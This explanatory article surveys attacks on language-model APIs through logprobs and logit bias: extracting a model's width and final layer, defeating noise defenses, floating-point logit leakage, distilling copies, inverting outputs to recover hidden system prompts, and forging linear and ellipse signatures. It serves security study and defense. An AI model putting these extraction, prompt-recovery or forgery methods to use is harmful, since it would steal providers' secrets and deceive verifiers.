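A careful attacker can get around ordinary noise added to the logits, though adding it sounds easier than the other defenses. The attacker can cancel most of the noise that varies between queries by sending the same prompt repeatedly and averaging the answers, while noise that is always the same adds at most one to the count of dimensions.

*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) borrows a solution from watermarking, which uses a secret key to nudge a model's choice of tokens so that the model's owner can later recognize the text. The noise it proposes depends on a secret key and on the vector $h$. Different prompts get unrelated noise, but the same prompt always gets the same noise, so an attacker can't remove it by repeating the prompt and averaging the results.

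They tested this on Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with a width of 4,096, using 10,000 random two-token prompts. In one series of tests, they added a constant to a random half of the logits. With a constant of 0.1, the singular values still dropped sharply at 4,096. At 0.5 only a bend remained, and at 1 or 2 nothing was visible. The drop was less robust than in Khilar's artificial model, where it survived noise as large as the logits, probably because some of a real model's 4,096 directions are much weaker than others and noise hides the weak ones first.

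Other kinds of noise also failed. Multiplying each list of logits by a random factor ruined the model's output without hiding the width, since a rescaled list stays in the same subspace. The researchers also tried sorting the noise into the same order as the logits to preserve the ranking of the tokens, but the sorted noise revealed the width even without the logits.

Their preferred method multiplies the logits by a random factor between 1 and 4, applies a function called softplus, and then adds noise. Softplus leaves large positive logits almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones toward zero, without changing their order. The table compares this method with simpler versions. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and perplexity measures how improbable the model's text is according to a second model, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of the total probability that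 moves between tokens.

| Version of Mistral-7B | MMLU score | Perplexity | Width hidden | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8% | 3.40 | no | 0% |
| Random noise on a quarter of the logits | 55.3% | 3.58 | yes | 14% |
| Adding 3 to a tenth of the logits | 44.8% | 6.43 | yes | 47% |
| Softplus, then random noise on a quarter of the logits | 56.6% | 3.37 | yes | 50% |

Boyle and colleagues conclude that the softplus version protects the width while keeping the model useful. The first two score columns support this, but they mostly test the model's top choices. To measure perplexity, the researchers generated text at a temperature of 0.1, where a model nearly always picks the most probable token. The last column is more worrying for anyone who uses the logprobs. If half the probability has moved, a developer can't rely on the logprobs to decide which answers need a human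 check, and text sampled at an ordinary temperature could get noticeably worse.

The protection may also fail against attacks that haven't been tried. When Boyle and colleagues added a constant after softplus instead of random noise, they undid much of the disguise and got an estimate of about 3,600. None of their attacks worked against the random version, but they leave a fuller search for attacks to others.

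### What still leaks

Customers can use logit bias to learn about a model's logits even when an API returns only text. In the soup example, a customer can set the temperature to 0, so the model always writes its top token, then raise the bias on "salty" step by step. If the model still writes "hot" at 1.99 but writes "salty" at 2.01, the gap between their logits must be about 2. OpenAI's March 2024 patch doesn't prevent this, because the bias still affects the text.

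Carlini and colleagues needed 10 queries per logit with a simple search of this kind. Adjusting many tokens at once reduced this to 3.7, with a precision of 18 bits. The attack that uses logprobs needs only a quarter of a query per logit, so the best text-only version takes about 15 times as many queries. They estimated that the text-only version costs roughly 10 times as much. At that rate, finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would have cost about $2,000 instead of $200.

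Finlayson and colleagues doubted that expense alone would protect a model for long. They estimated that recovering the model image of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo with an older text-only method would cost about $16,000. But only one person has to pay, because once the image is public, anyone can reconstruct a complete output from the scores of about $d$ tokens instead of 100,000. The image would stay useful until the provider changed the final layer.

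Carlini and colleagues suggest that temperature and top-k settings, like logit bias, could reveal logits over many queries if customers can set them freely. Top-k sampling restricts the model's choice to the k most probable tokens.

Access to logprobs had become scarce by October 2025, when Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering it, and then only for a handful of models and through "ad hoc querying workarounds". They were wrong that OpenAI was the only one, since Google had introduced logprobs for Gemini 2.5 that July.

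More recently, *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) showed that rounding can reveal the actual size of the logits, even though logprobs and logit bias should reveal only the gaps between them. Computers store large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so the rounded sum of a logit and a bias depends on how large the logit is. For example, suppose one model has logits of 30 and 28 and another has logits of 29.875 and 27.875. The gap is 2 in both, so all the probabilities are the same, but a certain pair of biases makes the first token win in one model and the second token win in the other.

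Using such biases, Chen and Gong recovered exact logits from the choice of tokens alone. Under their assumptions about the arithmetic and the range of the logits, a pair takes at most 52 queries. They tested the method on 11 open-weight models. They also ran one of these on three widely used model-serving programs and recovered logits for all 128 test prompts on each, averaging about 120 calls per prompt. They extracted the whole final layer of a toy model with 260,000 parameters, again in unknown coordinates, including the part that centring removes. That part has no effect on the model's probabilities, so it is of little use to someone copying the model.

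The remedy is to subtract the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias. Two models whose logits differ only by a constant then look identical to API users. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed all 2,578 differences the attack had produced. It also left the chosen token unchanged under all 9,216 randomly generated biases, but sometimes changed it under biases tuned to produce a near tie. The researchers ran all their tests on their own machines, and it isn't known how many commercial services add the bias in a way that leaks.

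### What customers can get in late 2026

Reasoning models have reduced access to logprobs much further than the patches did. In the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had lost logprobs by moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini asked how else to score the model's confidence. A reply said that no OpenAI reasoning model had offered them, including the first, o1-preview. But a user in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quoted an error message to the same effect and still got some logprobs from GPT-5.1.

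OpenAI's newer models increasingly don't let customers turn off reasoning to get logprobs, according to its current guide. GPT-6 Sol allows this, but its replacement, GPT-6.1 Sol, does not. OpenAI still sells some older models that answer without reasoning, and in October 2026 its reference page listed no shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1.

Google's newest models lack logprobs too, and Anthropic still offers neither logprobs nor logit bias.

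OpenAI's support for logit bias is less clear. The reference page still describes it but warns that support varies by model, particularly among reasoning models. OpenAI's list of settings to remove when a GPT-6 model is reasoning includes temperature but not logit bias. Even if the reasoning models accept logit bias, the text-only attack would be harder than in 2024, because a customer can't set the temperature to 0 to make the model always choose its top token. The customer also can't see the reasoning that comes before the first visible word, and that reasoning may differ from one query to the next.

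## The case for closing the leak and the case for keeping it

The two groups that found the leak disagreed about whether to close it. Carlini and colleagues treated it as a vulnerability to be fixed. Finlayson and colleagues thought its benefits outweighed the harm to providers, and saw no need for them to change their APIs.

### The two arguments

The case for closing the leak runs as follows:

1. A model's width and final layer are valuable secrets.
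2. An API that returns logprobs and accepts a logit bias exposes them.
3. Exposing them helps rivals copy the model or helps attackers.
4. Therefore the provider should withhold the scores.

The case for keeping it starts from the customer's side:

1. Customers can't otherwise check which model a provider is serving.
2. The scores let them check.
3. The harm from exposure is small.
4. Therefore the provider should leave access open.

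Neither group disputes that the APIs of early 2024 exposed a model's width and final layer, because the experiments on OpenAI's models showed it. The evidence about signatures and monitoring bears on whether customers need the scores and how well checks based on them work. The two groups directly disagree only about how much harm the leak does.

Even if both sides agreed on how much harm the leak does, they might still disagree about closing it, because the provider loses secrets while customers gain a way to check the provider. A provider that considers only its own interests could close the leak to avoid even a small loss. Finlayson and colleagues reply that providers benefit too, because customers are more likely to trust a provider they can check, and a provider can use its model image to establish its model's identity.

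The case for closing the leak also works only if withholding the scores would prevent the harm. If a rival can copy a model about as well from its text alone, the provider gives up a useful feature for little protection.

### What outsiders gain from the width and final layer

OpenAI evidently saw some value in these secrets, since it asked the researchers not to publish the widths of its gpt-3.5-turbo models. But Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the final layer. They worried more about later attacks. Nobody had previously extracted precise information about a deployed transformer, and having one layer might make other attacks easier. An attacker could also compare the final layers of fine-tuned versions of a model to infer whether the provider's fine-tuning service changes that layer.

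Finlayson and colleagues argue that a competitor who knows a model's width can't use it to improve its own model. Much the same is true of the final layer. It holds only about 2 percent of the parameters in a model like LLaMA 7B, and it works only with vectors $h$ from a network trained to match it, so a competitor would still have to train the rest of the model.

Finlayson and colleagues describe one way to exploit the final layer. If one token's row in $W$ is the average of two other rows, its logit is always the average of the other two tokens' logits. It can therefore never be the highest, and the model can never choose that token at a temperature of 0. Someone who knows the model image can find such tokens and use them in prompts to provoke unexpected behavior. However, Finlayson and colleagues cite Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), who found that such tokens are rare in practice.

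No published work has yet shown the feared extension to deeper layers on a commercial API. Hasan and Vassilev's attack needs access to model internals that API customers don't have.

Outsiders can still estimate a model's width after a provider removes logit bias, though at great expense. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed an API that returns only the logprob of the token the model has just written. They sent thousands of strange prompts, with characters from many alphabets, emoji and Braille, up to a million times each. At a temperature of 2, the model answered with a wide variety of tokens, and some of them appeared in response to most of the prompts. The researchers arranged the logprobs of these shared tokens in a matrix and estimated the model's width much as before.

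In tests on 32 open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimated width was off by 23 percent on average and exactly right for four models. For a true width of 4,096, an error of 23 percent would give an estimate of about 3,150 or 5,040. The attack typically took around 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. Carlini and colleagues had paid $200 to find the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Removing logit bias therefore protects the width fairly well, though a determined outsider can still get a rough figure.

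Some clues to a model's size don't depend on scores. A model with more layers takes longer to process a long prompt, and Ellis and colleagues used this delay to estimate the number of layers and the total number of parameters. Given an accurate width, their estimates were off by about 53 percent on average for models with at least three billion parameters. They ran the models on their own machines, and delays on a busy commercial service would be harder to interpret. They also describe a method by Li (2026) that requires only text. Li asks a model about obscure facts and compares its results with those of open-weight models of known size, since a larger model can memorize more facts.

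### Inferring the number format from 20 logprobs

Carlini and colleagues were right to expect other leaks. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (2026), by Zhang, Rando and colleagues including Carlini, showed that logprobs reveal the format in which a model stores its logits. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while BF16 uses 16 and is much coarser, with neighboring values near 1 about 0.008 apart.

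The method works because softmax shifts all the logits at one position by the same constant. Suppose a format could store only multiples of 0.25, and an API returned logprobs of −0.66, −1.16 and −1.91. Adding 0.16 to each gives −0.5, −1 and −1.75, which are all multiples of 0.25, so the logits could have been in that format. If the last logprob had been −1.83, no single shift would make all three fit. Real formats have uneven spacing, but the search is similar. With 20 logprobs, a coarse format like BF16 is very unlikely to fit by chance.

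Zhang and colleagues inferred that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 use FP32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use BF16. OpenAI's 2024 patch doesn't prevent this, because the method doesn't need logit bias. The patch also came with a longer list that provides the 20 logprobs the method uses.

The harm from this leak is probably very small. BF16 is a common format, and a rival learns nothing about the model's weights or training from it. The same measurement could help a customer notice that a provider has switched to a cheaper format without announcing it. A provider that wants to hide the format can add a little noise to the logprobs.

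### Copying a model with and without its scores

The larger commercial fear is that a rival will copy what a model can do. Finlayson and colleagues answer that copying was a known threat before 2024 and that the leak only makes it more efficient. Rivals can already distill a model from the text it generates. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether their attack increases that risk.

Scores contain more information than text. An outsider who sees only text would have to sample the next word of "The soup is too" about 820 times to estimate the 9.0 percent probability of "salty" with a standard error of one percentage point, while a top-3 list gives that probability in one query. But someone copying the model doesn't need precise probabilities for any particular prompt, because the new model can learn from one answer to each of millions of prompts.

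Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025), in *Clone What You Can’t Steal*, tried to use the leaked final layer as the starting point for a copy of distilGPT-2, an open-weight model with six layers and 81 million parameters. They recovered the final layer up to the unknown matrix $G$ and built new models around it. Keeping that layer fixed, they trained the other layers to match the target's probabilities on passages from Wikipedia. This can be done without knowing $G$, because the new layers can learn to produce vectors that fit the recovered matrix.

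The six-layer copy had a perplexity only 7.3 percent higher than the target's, and its internal vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.976 with the target's. Gharami and colleagues conclude that an attacker could build a faithful replica of a "production-grade" model, but their experiment doesn't support that conclusion.

- They made no comparison copy without the recovered layer, so the results don't show how much the leak helped.
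- The target had a perplexity of 1,826, which means that it predicted the text about as well as a random choice among 1,826 equally likely tokens. Small models of this kind normally score in the tens, so something was probably wrong with the test, and matching such a poor result is not much of an achievement.
- Each additional layer in their copies has about 7 million parameters, which leaves about 39 million for the rest of the model, almost all of them in the final layer. The attacker therefore started with nearly half of the model, compared with about 2 percent for LLaMA 7B.
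- They assumed that the API returns more than $d$ exact logits per query, or at least 769 for distilGPT-2.

Commercial APIs fall far short of that last requirement. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many companies' models. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 returned logprobs, between 5 and 20 per position. An attacker could once have used logit bias to collect the rest, but the training stage would have required doing this for every position in the training text. Gharami and colleagues say the whole attack takes fewer than 10,000 queries, but that figure apparently covers only the recovery of the final layer.

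The evidence that rivals try to copy models from text is much stronger. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Since Anthropic offers neither logprobs nor logit bias, the laboratories presumably had only text to work with. VentureBeat reported that, by Anthropic's account, MiniMax generated over 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on coding and tool use. Moonshot at one point tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

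Other American companies have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect model outputs, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Google had seen attackers use more than 100,000 prompts to try to clone Gemini.

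These accusations come from companies with a commercial interest in the matter, and they don't establish how good the resulting copies were. They do show that the companies worry about rivals copying a model through its outputs. A rival who wants a model's coding ability can collect examples of its code without knowing the model's width or final layer.

Copying can also harm the public if the copy lacks the original's safeguards, and that danger doesn't depend on logprobs either. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes copies of medical models that lacked the originals' safeguards after learning only from harmless exchanges.

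*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves that text alone is enough to imitate one class of models. In these models, the probabilities of all continuations of a prompt are a weighted sum of those for a set of $S$ reference prompts. The paper's algorithm chooses prompts, receives one random continuation for each, and learns to imitate the model to any desired accuracy. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the vocabulary, the length of the text and $S$.

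We can probably conclude little about commercial models from the theorem. A width of 4,096 limits the logits of the next token, but $S$ concerns the probabilities of whole continuations and could be vastly larger. Liu and Moitra do show that hiding the scores doesn't make copying impossible in principle.

Distillation is therefore a poor reason to worry about the final layer. It's a somewhat better reason to withhold logprobs altogether, because even a top-20 list gives a copier more information per query than text does. OpenAI's 2024 patch still let customers see the most probable tokens' scores. A provider could reasonably make either choice, but evidence that distillation is dangerous doesn't show that the patch was necessary.

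### Recovering hidden prompts

Prompt recovery can harm people other than the provider. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model usually gives the model a system message, a set of hidden instructions that comes before the user's text. These instructions may contain confidential information or have taken a lot of work to write.

The threat was known before the 2024 papers. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) recovered prompts from next-token probabilities. They also showed how to use logit bias to get those probabilities from an API that returned only text.

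Nazir and colleagues made such attacks much more successful. They trained a second model, called an inverter, on two million prompts and the logprobs the target model produced in response, then tested it on reconstructing prompts it hadn't seen. The earlier method used the logprobs at only one position because collecting a complete list was so expensive. Nazir and colleagues needed only about $d$ scores per position. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they put this at around 4,600 scores instead of 100,277, so an attacker could examine 21 positions for less than the previous cost of one.

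The additional positions help because a model often reveals parts of its prompt only later in its answer. The table shows how many prompts each method recovered word for word, with results from Nazir and colleagues in the last three columns.

| Type of prompt | Llama 2 Chat, text only | Llama 2 Chat, logprobs at 1 position | Llama 2 Chat, logprobs at 32 positions | Llama 2 Chat, logprobs at 64 positions | Llama 3 Instruct, logprobs at 32 positions |
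|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions similar to the training prompts | 21% | 23% | 45% | 51% | 33% |
| Requests for code | 17% | 8% | 57% | 60% | 22% |
| Conversations with an assistant | 1% | 7% | 10% | 13% | 5% |

These results weaken Finlayson and colleagues' reply that the leak only makes known attacks more efficient, because a large enough gain in efficiency can make a different attack practical. Attackers who can get scores more efficiently can use many more of them, and the share of code requests recovered rose from 17 to 60 percent.

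The attack is harder to carry out than the table suggests. Nazir and colleagues ran the target models themselves, so they could read every logprob directly, and they used 16 or 32 positions per training prompt. Collecting 4,600 scores at each of 16 positions for two million prompts would take about 37 billion API calls, at four new scores per call. An attacker might manage with fewer examples, but can't easily avoid the problem by training on a different model. An inverter trained on Llama 2 did much worse than the text-only method when applied to Mistral 7B. It scored 38 on ordinary instructions, against 61 for the text-only method, on a scale of word overlap where 100 is perfect.

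System messages, the most likely target, were also much harder to recover than ordinary prompts. On two collections of these messages, the inverter scored 38 and 34 on the same scale for Llama 2 Chat, while the text-only method scored 25 and 32. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the inverter's scores to 51 and 44. An attacker would learn some of the wording and perhaps the general purpose, but usually not the exact instructions.

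An attacker also needs scores for text that the model wrote under someone else's hidden prompt. On an ordinary API, customers write their own prompts and see scores only for their own requests, so offering logprobs doesn't by itself expose one customer's prompts to another. A hidden prompt is at risk if a company lets users of its chatbot request logprobs and set logit bias, or if the provider adds its own hidden instructions.

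Nazir and colleagues point out that removing logit bias blocks this attack. Without waiting for the provider to do that, a company that builds a chatbot can use the logprobs itself but return only text to its users, which limits them to the weaker text-only attacks.

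## Output probabilities as evidence of which model produced them

The model image can show which model an output came from, as well as how wide a closed model is. A complete list of logprobs, once centred, lies in the image of the model that produced it and almost certainly outside the image of any unrelated model. Finlayson and colleagues called this a signature in 2024, and in 2025 they described a second, the ellipse signature, which is much harder to fake.

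### Signatures, watermarks and fingerprints

A **signature** is a mathematical property of a model's outputs that links them to that model. It follows from the architecture and trained parameters, so no one has to add it, and it is present even if the provider doesn't know about it.

A **watermark** is a signal the provider adds on purpose, usually by favoring certain tokens according to a secret key. A detector needs a passage long enough for the preference to show up statistically, whereas the scores at a single position are enough to check a signature. Most watermarks also depend on the software around the model. As Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) explain in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, someone who obtains the parameters and skips the watermarking step gets unmarked text. Developers can train the watermark into the parameters instead, but it then fades quickly with further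 training.

A **fingerprint** is meant to survive such changes, so developers can show that someone else's product derives from their model. Some developers train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. Others look for patterns already present in the model's behavior.

Despite its title, *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fingerprint of the second type. The developer asks the suspect model ordinary questions about logic, programming and mathematics, and needs only text in reply. The developer then runs the original model and three unrelated models over each answer and records the logprob each model assigns to every token. A small neural network uses these logprobs to classify the suspect as closer to the original or to the unrelated models.

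The researchers' tests included models they had fine-tuned, merged with other models, compressed to fewer bits or given a new system message. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 3 percent of independent models, the method correctly flagged 93 percent of the versions derived from one DeepSeek model and all of those derived from Qwen2.5-7B. It flagged only 54 percent of those derived from Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 74 percent for an older method.

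A signature would miss many of these suspect models, because even a slight change to the final layer alters it. But it can distinguish two versions of the same model, which a fingerprint is designed to treat as one.

### Testing an output against a model image

In the earlier example with four tokens, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is always the first minus the second. The list (5, 1, 6, 4) meets both conditions, so it lies in the image. The list (5, 1, 6, 5) fails the second condition, and the nearest list in the image is about (5.33, 0.67, 6, 4.67), which is 0.58 away. If the distance is zero, apart from rounding error, the model could have produced the output.

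With a real model, the tester collects $d$ independent outputs and finds the weighted sum of them that comes closest to the disputed output. The tester needs API access to each candidate model and complete lists of scores from it, but not the model's parameters or the prompt behind the disputed output.

Finlayson and colleagues tried this on Pythia-70M, whose developers published checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training). They took an output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 and measured its distance from the images of several checkpoints and similar models. The output fit the image of its own checkpoint, but not the images of the previous checkpoint, the next checkpoint or any of the other models.

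The geometry makes this plausible. Two different planes through the origin of three-dimensional space share only a line, so a point on one plane is unlikely to lie on the other. Pythia-70M's image has 512 dimensions in a space of about 50,000, and two unrelated subspaces of those sizes normally share only the origin. Neighboring checkpoints are closely related, but the experiment shows that a little more training still moves the image by more than rounding error. One output from one small model is weak evidence, but later tests of the ellipse signature on larger models support the same conclusion.

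Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a test of ownership. The owner keeps a copy of the final layer and checks whether logits from a suspect's API lie in that layer's image. The test identifies only the final layer, because a company can fine-tune every other layer without changing the image. Yang and Wu therefore go too far when they argue that two different models can't have the same image.

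Fine-tuning the final layer moves the image, so someone who has copied an open-weight model can escape detection by training it slightly. Finlayson and colleagues call the test one-sided because a match is evidence of copying, but a mismatch doesn't rule it out.

### Why the linear signature is easy to forge

A match is also weaker evidence if the suspect had a reason to fake it. Membership of the image is a linear signature, so every weighted sum of genuine outputs also passes the test. In the example, the average of the genuine outputs (2, 1, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 4, −2) is (1.5, 2, 3.5, −0.5), which lies in the image even if the model never produced it.

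A dishonest seller can use this to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. The seller extracts the expensive model's image once. For each request, the seller then runs the cheap model and replaces its list of logprobs with a similar list from the expensive model's image, so the cheap model's answer carries the expensive model's signature.

In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that extracting the image of a closed model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost between $410 and $2,724, depending on how consistent the API's answers were. Extracting the image of an open-weight model costs nothing. A copy built around a recovered final layer, like Gharami and colleagues' copy of distilGPT-2, also passes the test, because all its outputs lie in the original's image.

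### From a sphere to an ellipse

The ellipse signature also depends on normalization, the step that gives the internal vector a fixed length just before the final layer. With RMSNorm, that length is $\sqrt{d}$. Finlayson and colleagues use a length of 1 to simplify the explanation:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

Vectors of length 1 lie on a circle in two dimensions and on a sphere in more. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, sometimes adds a learned bias, and applies the final layer $W$. These steps stretch, rotate and shift the sphere into an ellipse, or strictly a hyperellipsoid in many dimensions.

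Adding normalization to the four-token example, with learned multipliers of 2 and 1, can show this. If the internal vector for a prompt is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, normalization turns it into (0.6, 0.8), and the multipliers turn that into (1.2, 0.8). The final layer then gives logits of 1.2, 0.8, 2.0 and 0.4.

The logit of token 1 is always twice the first normalized coordinate, and the logit of token 2 equals the second. Since the squares of the two coordinates add up to 1,

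$$\left(\frac{\ell_1}{2}\right)^2 + \ell_2^2 = 1$$

This is the equation of an ellipse twice as wide as it is high. To test a list, a verifier undoes the final layer and the multipliers, then measures the length of the resulting vector. The verifier uses the difference between that length and 1 as the list's distance from the ellipse.

| List | Logits | In the image? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the internal vector (3, 4) | 1.2, 0.8, 2.0, 0.4 | yes | 1 |
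| Output for the internal vector (4, −3) | 1.6, −0.6, 1.0, 2.2 | yes | 1 |
| Average of the two | 1.4, 0.1, 1.5, 1.3 | yes | 0.71 |

The average passes the linear test but fails the ellipse test. The method works equally well with logprobs, because centring is a linear step that turns one ellipse into another.

Real normalization layers add a tiny constant to avoid division by zero, so genuine outputs lie just inside the ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues found that this effect shrinks as models get larger.

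Researchers tested the ellipse signature on four open-weight models, Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss 20B, and on the second-to-last checkpoint of Olmo 2. Because the models have different vocabularies, the researchers took the tokens that all of them share and moved each model's outputs into the images of the others, changing the probabilities of the shared tokens as little as possible. This forged the linear signature, so only the ellipse could distinguish the models. Each model's outputs were always closest to that model's own ellipse, by several orders of magnitude. Even the two Olmo 2 checkpoints were easy to distinguish.

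The result is convincing for complete, unaltered outputs, which the researchers could get because they ran the models themselves. An API that returns fewer than $d$ scores per position allows only a weaker check. If a customer of the example model could see only the logit of token 1, a value of 3 would rule the model out, since the ellipse extends from −2 to 2, but a value of 1.4 would fit many other models as well.

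### What it costs to extract the ellipse

To forge outputs freely, an attacker would first have to work out the ellipse from genuine ones. In two dimensions, the general equation for a curve of this kind is

$$Q_{11}x_1^2 + Q_{12}x_1x_2 + Q_{22}x_2^2 + P_1x_1 + P_2x_2 = 1$$

An ellipse in two dimensions has five unknown coefficients. Each output supplies one equation, so five outputs are enough to find them. An ellipsoid in $d$ dimensions has $d(d+3)/2$ coefficients, so doubling $d$ roughly quadruples the number of outputs the attacker needs. Extracting the image of the model's output layer takes only $d$ outputs.

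The price rises even faster, roughly with the cube of the width, because each output also requires the scores of about $d$ tokens. The table shows Finlayson and colleagues' estimates based on OpenAI's September 2025 prices.

| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Price of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper limit) | 10,813,574 | $150,699 |
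| Llama 3 70B, at gpt-4-turbo's price | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16,487,421 |

The numbers of outputs are slightly lower than the formula gives because LayerNorm removes one dimension. If gpt-3.5-turbo's width is really 4,096, the price falls to roughly $100,000. But the estimates don't account for OpenAI's March 2024 patch, which makes each score considerably more expensive to get.

The attacker must then fit the ellipse to the outputs. Solving $n$ equations with $n$ unknowns by standard methods takes about $n^3$ steps. Since $n$ is proportional to $d^2$, the time grows as $d^6$, so doubling the width makes the fitting take 64 times as long. Finlayson and colleagues timed the fitting for widths from 8 to 256, which took minutes on 64 processors. Extrapolating to larger models, they estimated that it would take 4 years for babbage-002, 254 years for a Llama model with about 8 billion parameters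 and 16,167 years for Llama 3 70B. They warn that these figures are only meant to give an intuition.

The four-year figure for babbage-002 is probably too high. It fits the curve at a width of 2,048, the width of the older babbage model. At babbage-002's actual width of 1,536, the curve gives eight or nine months.

The other figures also make forgery look harder than it would be for a large company, because they describe a single machine. For a width of 4,096, $d^6$ is about 5 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a tenth of the arithmetic used to train LLaMA 7B. Memory is probably the bigger obstacle. A system of 8.4 million equations with as many unknowns has about 70 trillion coefficients, which take up about 560 terabytes at eight bytes each. Finlayson and colleagues found that graphics processors did not have enough memory for large models, and that approximate methods were too inaccurate. A well-funded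 laboratory with thousands of processors might still be able to solve the system. The researchers describe the difficulty as "far from a cryptographic security guarantee".

The largest language model whose ellipse Finlayson and colleagues extracted and compared with the true parameters had a million parameters and a width of 64. Carlini and colleagues' fitting method sometimes failed on small models, because the constant in the normalization layer moves the points off the ellipse and the method can then return a different curved surface. Finlayson and colleagues switched to a method that can return only ellipses. With tens of thousands of outputs, far more than the minimum of about 2,100, they closely recovered the ellipse's shape, position and orientation. They did not report whether outputs forged with the recovered ellipse would pass the test.

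### Forging an output without knowing the ellipse

These costs protect the signature only if a forger has to extract the ellipse first. Finlayson and colleagues know of no way around that step but can't rule one out. In their 2026 paper on token rankings, they distinguish between forging parameters and forging an output. Forging parameters means constructing a final layer with the same signature, and the 2025 results show that only this kind of forgery is hard. Forging an output means producing a single new list that passes the check, which could be much easier. They call this an open question.

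A forger can make one forgery of this kind in a single step if the model uses RMSNorm without a bias, as open models with RMSNorm generally do. The centre of such a model's ellipse is at zero, so changing the sign of every centred logit in a genuine output gives another point on the ellipse. In the example, (−1.2, −0.8, −2.0, −0.4) passes both the linear test and the ellipse test. The result is useless as a fake answer because the least likely token becomes the most likely, but it is a new output that passes the check, and the forger can make it without knowing the ellipse.

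A forger who can consult the verifier can produce more useful forgeries. For a model with 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, each output must satisfy about 124,000 conditions to lie in the image and just one more, the correct length, to lie on the ellipse. The average in the table has a length of 0.71. If the verifier reveals that number, the forger can divide every logit by it and get (1.98, 0.14, 2.12, 1.84), which passes. Even a yes-or-no answer helps the forger. If the verifier accepts errors of 0.1 percent, a forger can cover every scaling factor from one half to two in about 1,400 attempts. A verifier should therefore never reveal the length, and should limit the number of lists that anyone can submit.

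Temperature causes a related problem, since it also rescales the logits. At a temperature of 0.5, the genuine outputs in the example have a length of 2 instead of 1. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a verifier can still recognize the model, because all of its outputs are scaled by the same factor. But this requires several outputs at the same temperature. If the verifier doesn't know the temperature, a single forged list with a length of 0.71 looks just like a genuine output at a temperature of 1.41.

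### The ellipse as a shared secret

Checking an output against a known ellipse is much easier than finding an unknown ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues propose a check based on this difference that works like a message authentication code, a standard tool in cryptography. Two parties share a secret key, which the sender combines with the message to compute a short tag. The sender then sends the tag with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if the tags match, the message came from someone who has the key.

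In this proposal, the provider gives the ellipse to a trusted third party as the key. The model's logprobs are both the message, because they contain the probabilities, and the tag, because they lie on the ellipse. The third party needs only the parameters of the final layers. It could instead rerun the prompt on a copy of the whole model, but a provider may not want to hand over the model or its hidden instructions.

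They illustrate the proposal with a lawsuit. Suppose the law requires providers to deposit their models' ellipses with a third party. A user sues over a harmful answer, and the provider denies that its model wrote it. The third party checks the logprobs that the user saved. If the logprobs lie on the model's ellipse, the user almost certainly didn't make them up.

Passing this check doesn't prove that the model wrote the answer, because the check covers each position separately. Suppose a user wants to claim falsely that a chatbot wrote "Take ten tablets". The user can ask it harmless questions until it has produced one list with "Take" as the most probable token, one with "ten" and one with "tablets", then present the three lists in that order. All three would pass because the chatbot did produce each list.

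Finlayson and colleagues suggest two defenses against such splicing. The third party could have access to a database of everything the model has produced, but this would be expensive to maintain and would hold every customer's conversations. Or it could train an inverter like Nazir and colleagues' to reconstruct the earlier text from the logprobs. If the logprobs from the second half of an answer don't fit the first half, someone has probably tampered with the answer. Noticing a mismatch is easier than recovering a prompt exactly, but no one has yet shown that an inverter can do it reliably enough for a court.

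A user can also mislead the court without any splicing, by telling the model to repeat a harmful sentence and then presenting only the reply. The reply would pass the check, because the model did produce it and the check doesn't involve the prompt. The third party would need reliable evidence of what the user asked, and the obvious source is the provider's logs.

A provider could also cheat by depositing the ellipse of one version of its model, serving a slightly different version, and then pointing out that the disputed output fails the check. This could work because any change to the final layer alters the ellipse, and the Olmo 2 test shows that the training between two checkpoints is enough for a verifier to tell them apart. A failed check is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one. To prevent this kind of cheating, the law would have to require a new deposit for every version,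 and the third party would have to occasionally buy outputs as an ordinary customer and compare them with the deposited ellipse.

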